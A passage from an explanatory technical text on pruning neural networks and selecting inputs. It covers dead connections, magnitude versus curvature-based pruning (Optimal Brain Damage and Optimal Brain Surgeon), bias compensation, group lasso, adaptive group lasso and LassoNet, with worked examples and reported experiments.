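Some pruning methods avoid the problem by design. SynFlow scores each connection by the combined strength of the complete paths that run through it, so a dead connection scores zero. It prunes in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores each time, so connections that die in one round disappear in the next. At 99% sparsity on LeNet-300-100, its effective compression was still 100 times. SNIP and GraSP instead use gradients to choose which weights to remove. SynFlow was far more accurate than both on this network at equal direct compression, but less accurate than both at equal effective compression.

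The gap was smaller in convolutional networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-18. These networks use a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to link one map of image features to the next, and the link survives as long as any weight in the kernel does. If random pruning keeps 1% of the weights, about 8.6% of the links made by nine-weight kernels survive.

Frankle and colleagues found very few dead connections at moderate sparsities. They pruned four convolutional networks before training, then shuffled the positions of the surviving weights within each layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, which suggested that the pruning methods had chosen useful proportions for each layer but not useful individual connections. Alternatively, shuffling might have reconnected dead weights, giving the shuffled networks more usable weights. At the highest sparsities that magnitude pruning after training can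 reach without losing accuracy (67% to 97%, depending on the network), shuffled networks had at most 0.26% more connected weights. At the highest sparsities in the study, 94.5% to 98.2%, the largest increase was 3.5%, so reconnection is an unlikely explanation.

Dead connections are a bigger problem for researchers who cut a network down to a single circuit. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for sparse sets of kernels that reproduce the response of one chosen filter, the convolutional counterpart of a hidden unit. One of the trained networks they studied was a version of the image classifier AlexNet that they had trained further with a sparsity penalty, and they counted how often its circuits lost every path from the image to the target filter.

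| Share of relevant kernels kept | Circuits with no path to their target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.1% | 80.7% |

A kernel is relevant here if it can influence the target filter in the full network. Hamblin and colleagues removed whole kernels, so a single leftover weight could not preserve a connection. Many circuits that stayed connected also contained dead ends. Some filters lost all their kernels and kept only a bias, and removing those biases usually made little difference. Extreme pruning can still succeed for some features. One AlexNet filter had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit of 13 closely tracked its responses.

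### Preventing dead ends during training

Researchers have since tried to stop dead ends from building up. Pasande and colleagues studied dynamic sparse training, in which a network is sparse from the start and regularly swaps its smallest weights for new connections in random places. They trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At 99.9% sparsity, only 48% of surviving connections lay on complete paths at the end of training when smaller layers started with a larger share of their connections, and 19% did when every pruned layer started with the same share.

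The losses are steep because a connection needs an unbroken path both from an input and to an output. If the inputs reach 60% of the units where a layer's connections start, and 60% of the units where those connections end lead to an output, only about 36% of the connections lie on complete paths.

Pasande and colleagues then changed the swapping rule so that it removes dead connections first and places most new ones where they complete a path. With the more favourable starting layout, over 98% of connections stayed on complete paths. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 35.3% of test images, up from 20.9%. At 99% sparsity, almost no connections were dead under either rule, and the two rules gave nearly the same accuracy. This suggests that dead connections caused much of the accuracy loss at 99.9% sparsity.

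*DADP* (2026) prunes by deleting any unit without an active incoming or outgoing path, and *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) includes a similar clean-up as an optional step. *CoNNect* (2025) uses a training penalty that favours strong paths from inputs to outputs. It shows mathematically that the connectivity measure behind the penalty does not depend on how many inputs feed the first unit on a path. The penalty can keep a network connected, but it does not by itself separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones.

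### Maps of connections per pixel

In a fully connected image network, each first-layer weight connects to one pixel, so counting the surviving connections for each pixel gives a map with the same layout as the image. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) made such maps for networks trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They repeatedly removed the smallest 30% of the weights in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained. With about 1% of the weights left, accuracy across 1,000 classes had risen from under 9% to over 12%.

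Connections were densest at the centre of the image, with some extra ones at the edges and corners. Pellegrini and Biroli report that the training photographs tend to have structure at the boundaries as well as in the centre, so the extra connections may not be like the leftover weights on MNIST's border pixels. Those pixels are always black, so their weights learn nothing, as *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) notes. Pellegrini and Biroli also found that less accurate networks had more uniform maps. The images alone do not create the structure, because when the same photographs were grouped into ten arbitrary classes, the surviving connections looked almost random, while ten meaningful classes produced clear local patterns.

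This makes it plausible that the edge pixels carry useful information, but Pellegrini and Biroli did not remove those pixels and measure the accuracy. They did run this kind of test on hidden units, and accuracy fell much faster when they removed the units with the most incoming connections than when they removed those with the fewest. A similar test for the edge pixels would replace them with their average values and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing equally many pixels elsewhere.

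*A Brain-inspired Algorithm for Training Highly Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test on Madelon, an artificial non-image dataset with 480 inputs that are pure noise. After sparse training, removing the 480 inputs with the fewest connections maintained or improved accuracy. In that case, the number of connections was a good guide to which inputs the network didn't need.

How to interpret a pixel map also depends on when in training it is made. *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?* (2022) tracks the connections during sparse training on MNIST. They start out spread evenly over the pixels. When a method for finding informative inputs guides the training, they concentrate in the middle, where the digits are, after one pass through the training data. They take longer to do so with random regrowth.

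If a network is pruned before training, a map of its surviving connections may reveal very little about which pixels it needs. Frankle and colleagues shuffled the surviving connections of LeNet-300-100 within each layer, which moved first-layer connections to different pixels. Accuracy after training fell only at the highest sparsities, if at all. When they had chosen the connections by magnitude after training, shuffling reduced accuracy at much lower sparsities. The choice of pixels mattered more in that case, so a map of those connections is better evidence.

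### Complete paths that contribute nothing

Removing dead ends still leaves connections that hardly matter. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a large weight whose only route to the target runs through a very small one, so almost none of its signal arrives. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines the circuits behind individual classes in a vision transformer. When pruning removed 70% or 90% of the network's weights, these circuits shrank by factors of about 3 and 9 respectively, close to the reduction in the whole network. They made up no smaller a share of the network's weights than before, so pruning had not concentrated the computation in a smaller fraction of the connections.

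Vysogorets and Kempe define a connection as inactive if its weight never affects the output, and they treat this as equivalent to having no complete path. A connection without a complete path does carry no information from the inputs, but an inactive connection can still have a complete path. In the six-connection network above, suppose all the hidden units are ReLU units without biases and the weight from A to C is −1. Unit C then always outputs zero, because A never outputs a negative number. The reachability procedure ignores the signs of weights, and the gradient shortcut replaces the −1 with 1, so both keep x₁ → A → C → y even though x₁ has no effect on the output.

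## When a small weight matters more than a large one

Weights along a path multiply, so the effect of any one of them depends on the others. The unit

1000 · ReLU(0.001 · x₁)

computes exactly the same function as ReLU(x₁). For x₁ = 0.6 the unit's total is 0.0006, and the outgoing weight turns it back into 0.6. The cut-off of 0.005 that Høyheim and colleagues used would delete the weight of 0.001 and the whole function with it. In 0.0001 · ReLU(5 · x₁), the weight on x₁ is 5,000 times larger, but the output for x₁ = 0.6 is only 0.0003. The same cut-off would keep the 5 and delete the 0.0001, leaving a dead end.

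Tanh units do not allow exact rescaling. But tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so 1000 · tanh(0.001 · x₁) also returns 0.6 to six decimal places when x₁ is 0.6. By Sussmann's theorem, this network's weights are unique up to a sign flip, yet the weight on x₁ is only 0.001.

### Pruning a rescaled network

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) tested how much rescaling can distort magnitude pruning in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For each channel (the output of one filter) between paired layers, they picked a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 at random, multiplied the channel's incoming weights by it and divided the outgoing weights by it, which left the network's function unchanged. After pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in the original training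 and retrained. The reset undid the rescaling, so any loss of accuracy came from the choice of weights to remove.

| Weights removed | By size, original network | By size, rescaled network | By path score, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 66.5% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

The percentages are accuracies on test images, and the unpruned network reached 67.7%. To find a weight's path score, one multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path through it and adds up the products. The weight of 0.001 above scores 0.001 × 1000 = 1, and the weight of 5 scores 0.0005. Gonon and colleagues prove that removing weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest absolute input value. The score uses no data and ignores signs, so silent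 units and units that cancel still score high.

Ranking units by the variance of their responses does not solve the problem. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can put ReLU units in any order by this measure. Multiplying each unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights gives a number that rescaling does not change.

### What a size penalty fixes and what it leaves open

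Rescaling did no harm to the original ResNet-18, perhaps because its training included weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. Among pairs of positive weights whose product is 1, the pair 1 and 1 has the smallest sum of squares, 2, while the pair 0.001 and 1,000 has a sum of about a million. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, give the general rule, the neural balance theorem. When a network minimises error plus a weight-decay penalty that excludes biases, the weights entering each ReLU unit have the same sum of squares as the weights leaving it. Balancing turns the 5 and the 0.0001 into two weights of about 0.022.

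The theorem describes the minimum, which training can take a long time to reach. With the learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.0005 from the black-pixel example, the gap between the two squared lengths shrinks by about 0.01% per step, so 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps. Even at the minimum, weights differ less in size than in effect. The contributions of the units with products of 1 and 0.0005 differ by a factor of 2,000, but their balanced weights differ by a factor of only 45.

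Weight decay also does not determine how many units are used to compute a function. A single unit that computes ReLU(x₁) with two weights of 1 has a penalty of 2. Ten thousand units with two weights of 0.01 each contribute 0.0001 · ReLU(x₁), so together they compute the same function, and their total penalty is also 2. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) proves that gradually merging such units keeps error plus penalty constant. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) likewise describes the best solutions only up to the order of the units and this kind of splitting. An L1 penalty does discourage splitting, because it is 2 for the single unit and 200 for the ten thousand units.

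Depending on the data, weight decay can permit many small weights even when no two units are copies. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, weight decay amounts to a penalty on the total change in slope of the fitted curve. If the data allow a gradual turn, ten changes in slope of 0.1 incur the same penalty as one change of 1. The exact fits with the smallest penalty can therefore include networks with arbitrarily many units, as Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) explain in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*. They study a penalty that raises each change in slope to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the penalty for the ten small changes rises to about 3.2, while the penalty for the single change is still 1. They prove that the exact fit to N data points with the smallest penalty then needs at most N − 2 units, and that a small enough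 p gives the fewest units possible.

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts the average from each unit's total and divides by its standard deviation. As Zhao and colleagues note, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same positive number then does not change the unit's normalised total, even without adjusting the outgoing weights. Incoming weights of 0.001 and 0.002 have the same effect as 1 and 2. A weight's size also depends on the measuring units of its input. Recording a length in metres instead of millimetres divides the input by 1,000, so the weight has to be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect. Standardising the inputs removes this difference in the first layer, but hidden units can still vary in how strongly they respond. A pruning score called Wanda, which *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models* (2025) describes, therefore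 combines the size of a weight with the size of the signal that enters it.

### How small weights add up

Suppose a unit has 1,000 incoming weights of 0.01, and each input has a variance of 1. If the inputs are independent, their weighted sum has a variance of 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. A single weight of 0.2 on another input with the same variance contributes a standard deviation of 0.2. Magnitude pruning with a cut-off of 0.05 would remove all 1,000 small weights and keep the large one, even though the small weights together contribute more.

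Correlation between the inputs makes the difference much larger. If all 1,000 inputs are identical, the weights act like one weight of 10, and the standard deviation is 10. A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of inputs gives 3.2, ten times the value for independent inputs. Removing any one of these weights would hardly change the output, so someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that all of them are dispensable.

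*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) reports a similar pattern in language models. Removing small weights did more damage on harder tasks. On one task, the model could lose up to 14% of its weights, smallest first, without performing worse, but only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Large weights can also be dispensable. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that zeroing the largest weights it singled out in five language models had no measurable effect.

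### Optimal Brain Damage

A better guide than size is the increase in error that a removal would cause. Testing every weight in turn is slow, so Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimate this increase from the curvature of the error. At a minimum, the error has no slope in any direction. If the weights change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the error rises by approximately

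½ (h₁₁δ₁² + h₂₂δ₂² + … + 2h₁₂δ₁δ₂ + …)

The numbers h are second derivatives of the error, and together they form a table called the Hessian. An entry such as h₁₁ measures how sharply the error curves when one weight changes, and h₁₂ measures how the effects of two weights interact. Le Cun and colleagues ignore the interactions. Removing a weight w means changing it by −w, so the estimated cost, which they call the saliency, is

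½ h w²

This formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the error is close to quadratic, and that removing several weights increases the error by the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Computing the required second derivatives takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

The curvature h depends on what comes before and after a weight in the network. If a weight connects an input directly to the output and the error is half the mean squared error, h is the average square of the input. A weight of 0.1 on an input whose average square is 400 then has a saliency of ½ × 400 × 0.01 = 2, while a weight of 1 on an input whose average square is 1 has a saliency of 0.5. In the rescaled unit at the start of this section, the curvature for the weight of 0.001 is a million times higher than for the weight of 1 in the original unit, which exactly offsets the smaller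 square. Gonon and colleagues prove that rescaling never changes the exact saliency, although it does change a common fast estimate that uses random numbers.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten and printed digits. Removing weights by saliency raised the training error much less than removing them by size. Random removal did so badly that its curve did not fit on the same graph. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 weights and perform almost as well as before. The researchers were surprised when saliency charts for an earlier network with 10,000 weights showed that several large groups of weights were expendable. They removed a whole layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits.

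The predicted error matched the actual error for the first 800 or so removals, about 30% of the weights. After that the prediction was too low, partly because the ignored interactions had begun to matter. The 1,000 weights of 0.01 show how large the effect of these interactions can be. If they feed the output directly, each has a saliency of 0.00005, so the predicted increase in error from removing them all is 0.05. That is correct if their inputs are independent, but if the inputs are identical the actual increase is 50.

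### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the interactions and let the other weights adjust. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the changes to the remaining weights that best make up for the loss of weight number q. The cost after this adjustment is

w² / (2 [H⁻¹]qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]qq is its diagonal entry for weight q. The remaining weights change by −w/[H⁻¹]qq times the corresponding entries in column q of H⁻¹. If the Hessian has no interactions, the formula reduces to ½ h w². Magnitude pruning goes further and in effect assumes that the error curves equally sharply in every direction.

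Suppose a network f = x₁ + x₂ fits its target perfectly. Both weights are 1, and the inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere.

1. Optimal Brain Damage puts the cost of removing x₁ at ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. This is exactly the rise in error if the other weight stays at 1.
2. The diagonal entries of the inverse are 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 1/0.0199, or about 50.25. Optimal Brain Surgeon puts the cost at 1/(2 × 50.25), or about 0.01.
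3. The off-diagonal entries of the inverse are −0.99/0.0199. The weight on x₂ therefore changes by 0.99, from 1 to 1.99.

The new network, 1.99x₂, reproduces nearly all of x₁'s contribution. Removing both inputs would raise the loss by 1.99, whereas adding the two saliencies gives an estimate of only 1.

Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on XOR, the two-switch light problem described earlier. Their network had two hidden units and nine weights, counting the biases. Magnitude pruning would remove the output unit's bias, which was the smallest weight. Optimal Brain Damage would remove the connection from the second input to the second hidden unit, and Optimal Brain Surgeon would remove that hidden unit's bias. After Optimal Brain Surgeon removed its choice, its adjustments to the remaining weights brought the error back to zero without any retraining. The other two methods left networks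 that couldn't solve the problem, however much they were retrained. In runs from other starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes picked a correct weight to remove, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

They also used the MONK's problems, three artificial benchmarks in which the network has to learn a logical rule. They compared against networks that other researchers had trained with weight decay.

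| Problem | Weights with weight decay | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Test accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

Hassibi and Stork argue that the pruned networks are simple enough that one can recover the logical rules from them. Nobody had pruned the weight-decay networks by size, so the table shows how many weights were unnecessary but doesn't show how well pruning by size would have worked. The evidence against pruning by size comes from the XOR network and from Le Cun and colleagues' digit reader.

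In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993) compared the two curvature methods on a network of 65 weights that controlled a voltage in a photocopier. With 34 weights left, the test error was 0.012 after Optimal Brain Surgeon, about the same as before pruning, and 0.023 after Optimal Brain Damage with retraining. On an artificial classification task, Optimal Brain Surgeon lowered the test error until it had removed 22 of 64 weights, whereas the error under Optimal Brain Damage tended to rise. The researchers suspect that retraining after each removal made the network fit the noise in the training data again, so the difference may not come only from the choice of weights.

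The main drawback of Optimal Brain Surgeon is the size of the Hessian, which has about 35 billion distinct entries for the 266,200 weights of LeNet-300-100. Hassibi and colleagues tried a reduced version that used only five directions of the Hessian, but it left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, far more than the full method did.

### Connections in use and connections the network could replace

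In the example with two correlated inputs, deleting the weight on x₁ increases the loss by 0.5 if the other weight stays fixed, but by only 0.01 if the other weight adjusts. The network currently relies on x₁, but it could do without it after that adjustment.

An ablation shows whether a network uses a connection only if the other weights stay fixed. Retraining before measuring the error tests whether a similar network could perform well without the connection. Most pruning studies report accuracy after retraining, so high accuracy in those studies is not evidence that the original network did not use the removed weights.

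Whether an input can be replaced also depends on which other inputs remain. Either input in the example is replaceable at first, but once x₁ has gone, removing x₂ increases the error by 1.98. A diagram of the pruned network would show one indispensable input, but not that the other could have served almost as well. The formula also takes no account of which input generates the target. If training on noisy data had left a weight of 0.9 on that input and 1 on its near-copy, Optimal Brain Surgeon would remove the weight of 0.9, because removing it would increase the error by 0.008 and removing the other would increase it by 0.010.

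The four-unit network from the hand-worked examples, whose weights on x₂ cancel, is a different case. Each of those weights has a positive saliency, but the cost after adjustment is zero because all four can shrink to zero together. Here replaceability gives the better answer about the input, which the network ignores. (The Hessian of such a network has no inverse, and Hassibi and Stork add a small constant to its diagonal to obtain one.)

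### Compensating with the bias

Pruning methods usually assume that the important weights are those whose removal does the most damage. Ballini, Muscarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Elimination-compensation pruning for fully-connected neural networks*, question this assumption, as Optimal Brain Surgeon did implicitly. When their method removes a weight, it adjusts only the bias of the unit that the weight feeds into. This takes much less computation than adjusting all the other weights, and it adds no connections.

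Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on a temperature spread evenly between 10 and 12, and a weight of 0.5 on an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Deleting the temperature weight shifts the unit's total by about 11, while deleting the other shifts it by 0.5 (root mean square). But adding 11 to the bias, as for the silent unit that read a temperature, corrects the average shift from deleting the temperature weight and leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.58. The two weights then look almost equally important. If the temperature varied only between 10.9 and 11.1, the remaining error would be 0.06, and the larger weight would be the one to remove.

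In a deep network, the effect of a weight or a bias on the output varies from example to example. Ballini and colleagues approximate both effects with first derivatives. If y_w and y_b are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weight w and the bias, the best change to the bias is

Δb = w · mean(y_w y_b) / mean(y_b²)

and the importance of the weight is the average of (w y_w − Δb y_b)², the squared change in output that remains. Computing this for all weights costs about as much as one backward pass of ordinary training. The method uses derivatives of the output because those of the error are close to zero after training, which leaves any ranking based on them at the mercy of numerical noise.

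Ballini and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on data from a simulated diffusion process, with and without added noise, using five sets of starting weights. On MNIST, it removed up to about half of the weights without significantly changing test error, before any retraining. They report that it improved significantly on classical methods overall. Their comparisons included magnitude pruning, a score that multiplies weight size by the gradient of the error, and random removal. A brute-force version deletes each weight in turn, compensates for the weight's average signal and measures the change in output. It was occasionally slightly better, but the computation it needs grows with the number of weights. They did not compare the method with Optimal Brain Damage or Optimal Brain Surgeon.

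A bias can replace only the constant part of a signal. The two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 both average zero, so the best change to the bias is zero, and removing either input still increases the loss by 0.5. Bias compensation therefore detects a connection that passes on a nearly constant signal, but not one that another input could replace.

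## Group lasso and its adaptive version on simulated data

An L1 penalty rarely removes an input, because it must set all of the input's weights to zero. Suppose the first hidden layer has 50 units and the penalty sets a random 90% of the first-layer weights to zero. The chance that a given input loses all 50 of its weights is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200.

Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on MNIST with 400 units in the first hidden layer. An L1 penalty followed by a cut-off set 91% of the first-layer weights to zero, but on average 658 of the 784 pixels still had at least one connection, and those pixels had about 43 each. Weight decay with a cut-off left 676 pixels connected, only 18 more than the L1 penalty, although it kept more than four times as many weights.

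### One penalty per input

Group lasso treats all the weights leaving an input as a unit. It minimises

prediction error + λ(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ + … + ‖vₚ‖)

where v₁ is the list of weights leaving the first input, p is the number of inputs, and ‖v₁‖ is the norm of the list, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. An input with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm of 0.5.

The effect is easiest to see in proximal gradient descent, a training method that alternates between an ordinary training step, which reduces the prediction error, and a step that reduces the norm of every input's weights by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, an input with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 has its norm reduced from 0.5 to 0.4, and its weights shrink proportionally, to 0.24 and 0.32. If an input's norm is below 0.1, all its weights become exactly zero. Ordinary training software still requires a cut-off for treating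 small weights as zero, as it does for the L1 penalty.

Scardapane and colleagues combined the group penalty with an L1 penalty and also grouped the weights leaving each hidden unit. On MNIST, their method left 582 pixels connected, with the same 97% test accuracy as the L1 penalty alone. On two other datasets, with 48 and 54 inputs, it removed only about one input on average. Nobody knows how many inputs in these datasets are irrelevant, so we can't tell from the counts whether the method removed the right ones.

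A penalty on the first layer alone can also fall while the network uses the same inputs as before. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, point out that first-layer weights can shrink and later ones grow without changing the network's output. For example, 1000 · ReLU(0.001 · x₁) equals ReLU(x₁). They add a small squared penalty on all the weights to prevent this rescaling.

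### Which weights the data determine

In analysing group lasso, Dinh and Ho assume, as before, that the target is a function the network can represent plus random noise. Every weight must lie between −A and A for some fixed A. The relevant inputs are those that affect the true function.

Their analysis starts from the set of all weight settings with the lowest possible expected error. Suppose the true function is 3 tanh(2x₁) and the network has three hidden units. Then the set includes

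f = 3 tanh(2x₁) + tanh(v·x₂) − tanh(v·x₂)

for every allowed value of v. The data cannot favour one value over another, because the last two terms always cancel.

The weights on relevant inputs are more constrained. Dinh and Ho prove that there is a positive number c such that the norm of each relevant input's weights is at least c at every setting in the set. Otherwise, some sequence of settings in the set would bring the norm for a relevant input toward zero. Because the weights are bounded, the sequence would have a limit point, also in the set, where that norm is exactly zero. The network at that point would compute the true function without using the input, which is impossible because the function depends on it.

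Irrelevant inputs have no such minimum. The hand-worked examples showed that an ideal network can keep large weights on them, but setting those weights to zero preserves the function and lowers the group lasso penalty. In the example, the norm for x₂ is √2 · |v|, so the penalty is smallest at v = 0. Dinh and Ho prove that if λ shrinks slowly enough as the number of examples n grows, the norms of all irrelevant inputs approach zero.

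How fast they approach it depends on the shape of the error near its minimum. If the error rises at least as fast as the distance from the set of ideal weights raised to a power ν, the bound on the norms is proportional to

(log n / n)^(1/(4(ν − 1)))

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has ν = 2, and flatter minima have larger ν. Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 10 million divides the bound by about 6 if ν = 2, but by less than 2 if ν = 4.

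### Why the weights may never reach zero

Norms can approach zero without reaching it, and a linear example shows why they may not reach it even with unlimited data. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A third input, x₃, has the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, but it plays no part in generating y. With one weight per input, group lasso is the same as the ordinary lasso. Let the prediction error be half the mean squared error, and let λ = 0.1.

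1. If the model uses only x₁ and x₂, the penalty shrinks both weights from 1 to 0.9. This leaves an error of 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ in the predictions.
2. That error is correlated with x₃. A small positive weight on x₃ reduces the prediction error at a rate of 0.12 per unit of weight and adds only 0.1 per unit to the penalty, so it pays to use x₃.
3. The best weights are about 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07.

With λ = 0.01, the weight on x₃ falls to 0.007 but not to zero. The rate in step 2 is always 1.2 times λ, so reducing λ never removes the advantage of using x₃. Luo and Halabi describe the same problem in neural networks, where group lasso shrinks the weights on relevant inputs too much and keeps irrelevant inputs to compensate.

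A cut-off could separate 0.07 from 0.86 here, but the analyst would have to know where to put it. Dinh and Ho leave open whether group lasso must fail in neural networks.

### The adaptive second stage

Adaptive group lasso trains the network again, using the norms from the first stage to set a separate penalty for each input. It minimises

prediction error + ζ(‖v₁‖/‖v̂₁‖^γ + … + ‖vₚ‖/‖v̂ₚ‖^γ)

where v̂₁ is the first input's list of weights after the first stage, γ is a positive power, and ζ sets the overall strength. With γ = 2, an input whose first-stage norm was 1 has a penalty factor of 1, and an input whose norm was 0.01 has a factor of 10,000. An input with a first-stage norm of exactly zero cannot return.

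In the linear example, the penalty factors are about 1.4 for x₁ and x₂ and 196 for x₃. With ζ = 0.1, putting weight on x₃ would reduce the error at a rate of about 0.16 per unit of weight but add 19.6 per unit to the penalty. The weight on x₃ is therefore exactly zero, while the weights on x₁ and x₂ are about 0.86.

A method is selection-consistent if the probability that it keeps exactly the relevant inputs approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. Dinh and Ho prove this for adaptive group lasso with group lasso as the first stage. Their proof that relevant inputs are kept relies on each of these inputs having a norm of at least c in all ideal weights. The first-stage norms of relevant inputs stay well above zero, so their penalty factors stay bounded. As ζ shrinks, the penalty on these inputs becomes negligible, and the second-stage weights approach the set of ideal weights, so the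 relevant inputs keep nonzero norms.

For irrelevant inputs, the proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the second stage leaves an irrelevant input with a norm r above zero.
2. Deleting its weights would raise the training error by at most M·r, where M is a constant that limits how quickly the error can change with the weights.
3. Deleting them would also reduce the penalty by ζ·r/‖v̂‖^γ, where ‖v̂‖ is the input's first-stage norm.
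4. As the number of examples grows, ‖v̂‖ approaches zero. If ζ shrinks slowly enough, the saving in step 3 eventually exceeds M·r. Deletion would then improve the total, so the original weights were not the minimum.

The same argument does not work for plain group lasso. Deletion would reduce the penalty by only λ·r, and since λ shrinks towards zero, this reduction need not exceed M·r.

### What the proof requires

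The activation functions must be analytic, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU because of its corner at zero. The size of the network, including the number of inputs, must stay fixed as the number of examples grows. The proof also relies on the earlier assumption of a positive input density, which rules out duplicate, constant and yes-or-no inputs. Inputs can be highly but not perfectly correlated, whereas proofs for the ordinary lasso usually need stricter conditions.

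The trained network may have more hidden units than the true function needs. In an earlier proof for one hidden layer of tanh units, Dinh and Ho relied on Sussmann's theorem and had to assume the network had no spare units. They wrote that selecting inputs would be "ill-defined" if an equivalent network could have weights on different inputs. The later proof avoids this difficulty because the penalty favours the equivalent networks with no weights on irrelevant inputs.

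*Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks* (2021) applies adaptive group lasso to hidden units instead of inputs, to remove spare units. It proves that, with enough data, the resulting network is very likely to have no more hidden units than the smallest sufficient network.

Both proofs by Dinh and Ho concern the exact minimum of the penalised error. Training a deep network may stop at a worse solution, so experiments are needed to see how the method performs in practice.

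### Fifty inputs, ten of them relevant

Dinh and Ho generated 100 datasets of 5,000 examples each from networks with three hidden layers of 20 units. They set all the weights on 40 of each network's 50 inputs to zero, drew the other weights at random, and added noise with a variance of 1 to the outputs. They trained with proximal gradient descent, so they did not need a cut-off, and chose the penalty strengths by test error.

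Adaptive group lasso found the exact set of ten relevant inputs in 63 of the 100 runs, while group lasso never did. Group lasso kept every relevant input in 99 runs but failed to remove the irrelevant ones. The adaptive version was very good at removing irrelevant inputs but sometimes removed relevant ones too. In one run, both methods removed every input and predicted a constant.

Choosing λ by test error may have put group lasso at a disadvantage. A larger λ removes more irrelevant inputs, but it also shrinks the weights on relevant ones, which makes predictions worse. The experiment examined the surviving connections only after λ was tuned for prediction, so it does not show that group lasso would have failed at every λ.

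In smaller experiments, Dinh and Ho used one hidden layer of ten tanh units, 1,000 examples and a cut-off of 0.001. Two of the five inputs were irrelevant. All three methods detected the relevant inputs well, but group lasso failed to exclude the irrelevant ones once the target contained noise. The adaptive version made the fewest false selections when its first stage was group lasso, and did less well when its first stage was training without a penalty.

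### Adding noise to real data

A common way to test selection on real data is to add columns of random numbers and see whether the method removes them. Dinh and Ho did this with the Boston housing data, which contain 506 records of house prices and 13 predictors. On the original data, group lasso kept all 13 predictors and the adaptive version kept 11. They then made 100 datasets, each with 13 added columns of random noise. Group lasso did poorly at separating the noise from the original predictors, and the adaptive version did better.

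This test is easier than many real problems because the added columns are independent of everything else, whereas an irrelevant input such as the wall temperature in the smelting cell can be highly correlated with a relevant one. The test also cannot show whether the adaptive version was right to remove two of the original predictors, because nobody knows which of them influence prices.

The selection can vary between runs. Dinh and Ho ran the adaptive method 100 times on another dataset, which contains answers to 54 statements about marriage from 170 couples, about half of them divorced. The method selected each of five statements more than 75 times and every other statement fewer than 50 times. Networks trained on those five alone predicted divorce with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 54. The five statements are therefore sufficient for prediction, but many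 of the others cover similar topics, and a different five might have done as well.

### LassoNet

LassoNet removes inputs in a single training procedure and ties all of an input's weights to one number. In *LassoNet* (2019), Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues add a direct connection from each input to the output, alongside the usual hidden layers:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ + g(x)

Here g is an ordinary network and θ₁ to θₚ are the direct weights. An L1 penalty applies only to the direct weights. Each weight from input j to a hidden unit must also satisfy

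|weight| ≤ M · |θⱼ|

If an input's direct weight θⱼ is zero, all its weights into the hidden layer must be zero too, so removing the direct weight removes the input. With the default M = 10, an input with a direct weight of 0.02 can have hidden-layer weights of at most 0.2. If M = 0, only the direct connections remain and the method becomes the ordinary lasso. As M grows without limit, the method approaches an ordinary network without a penalty.

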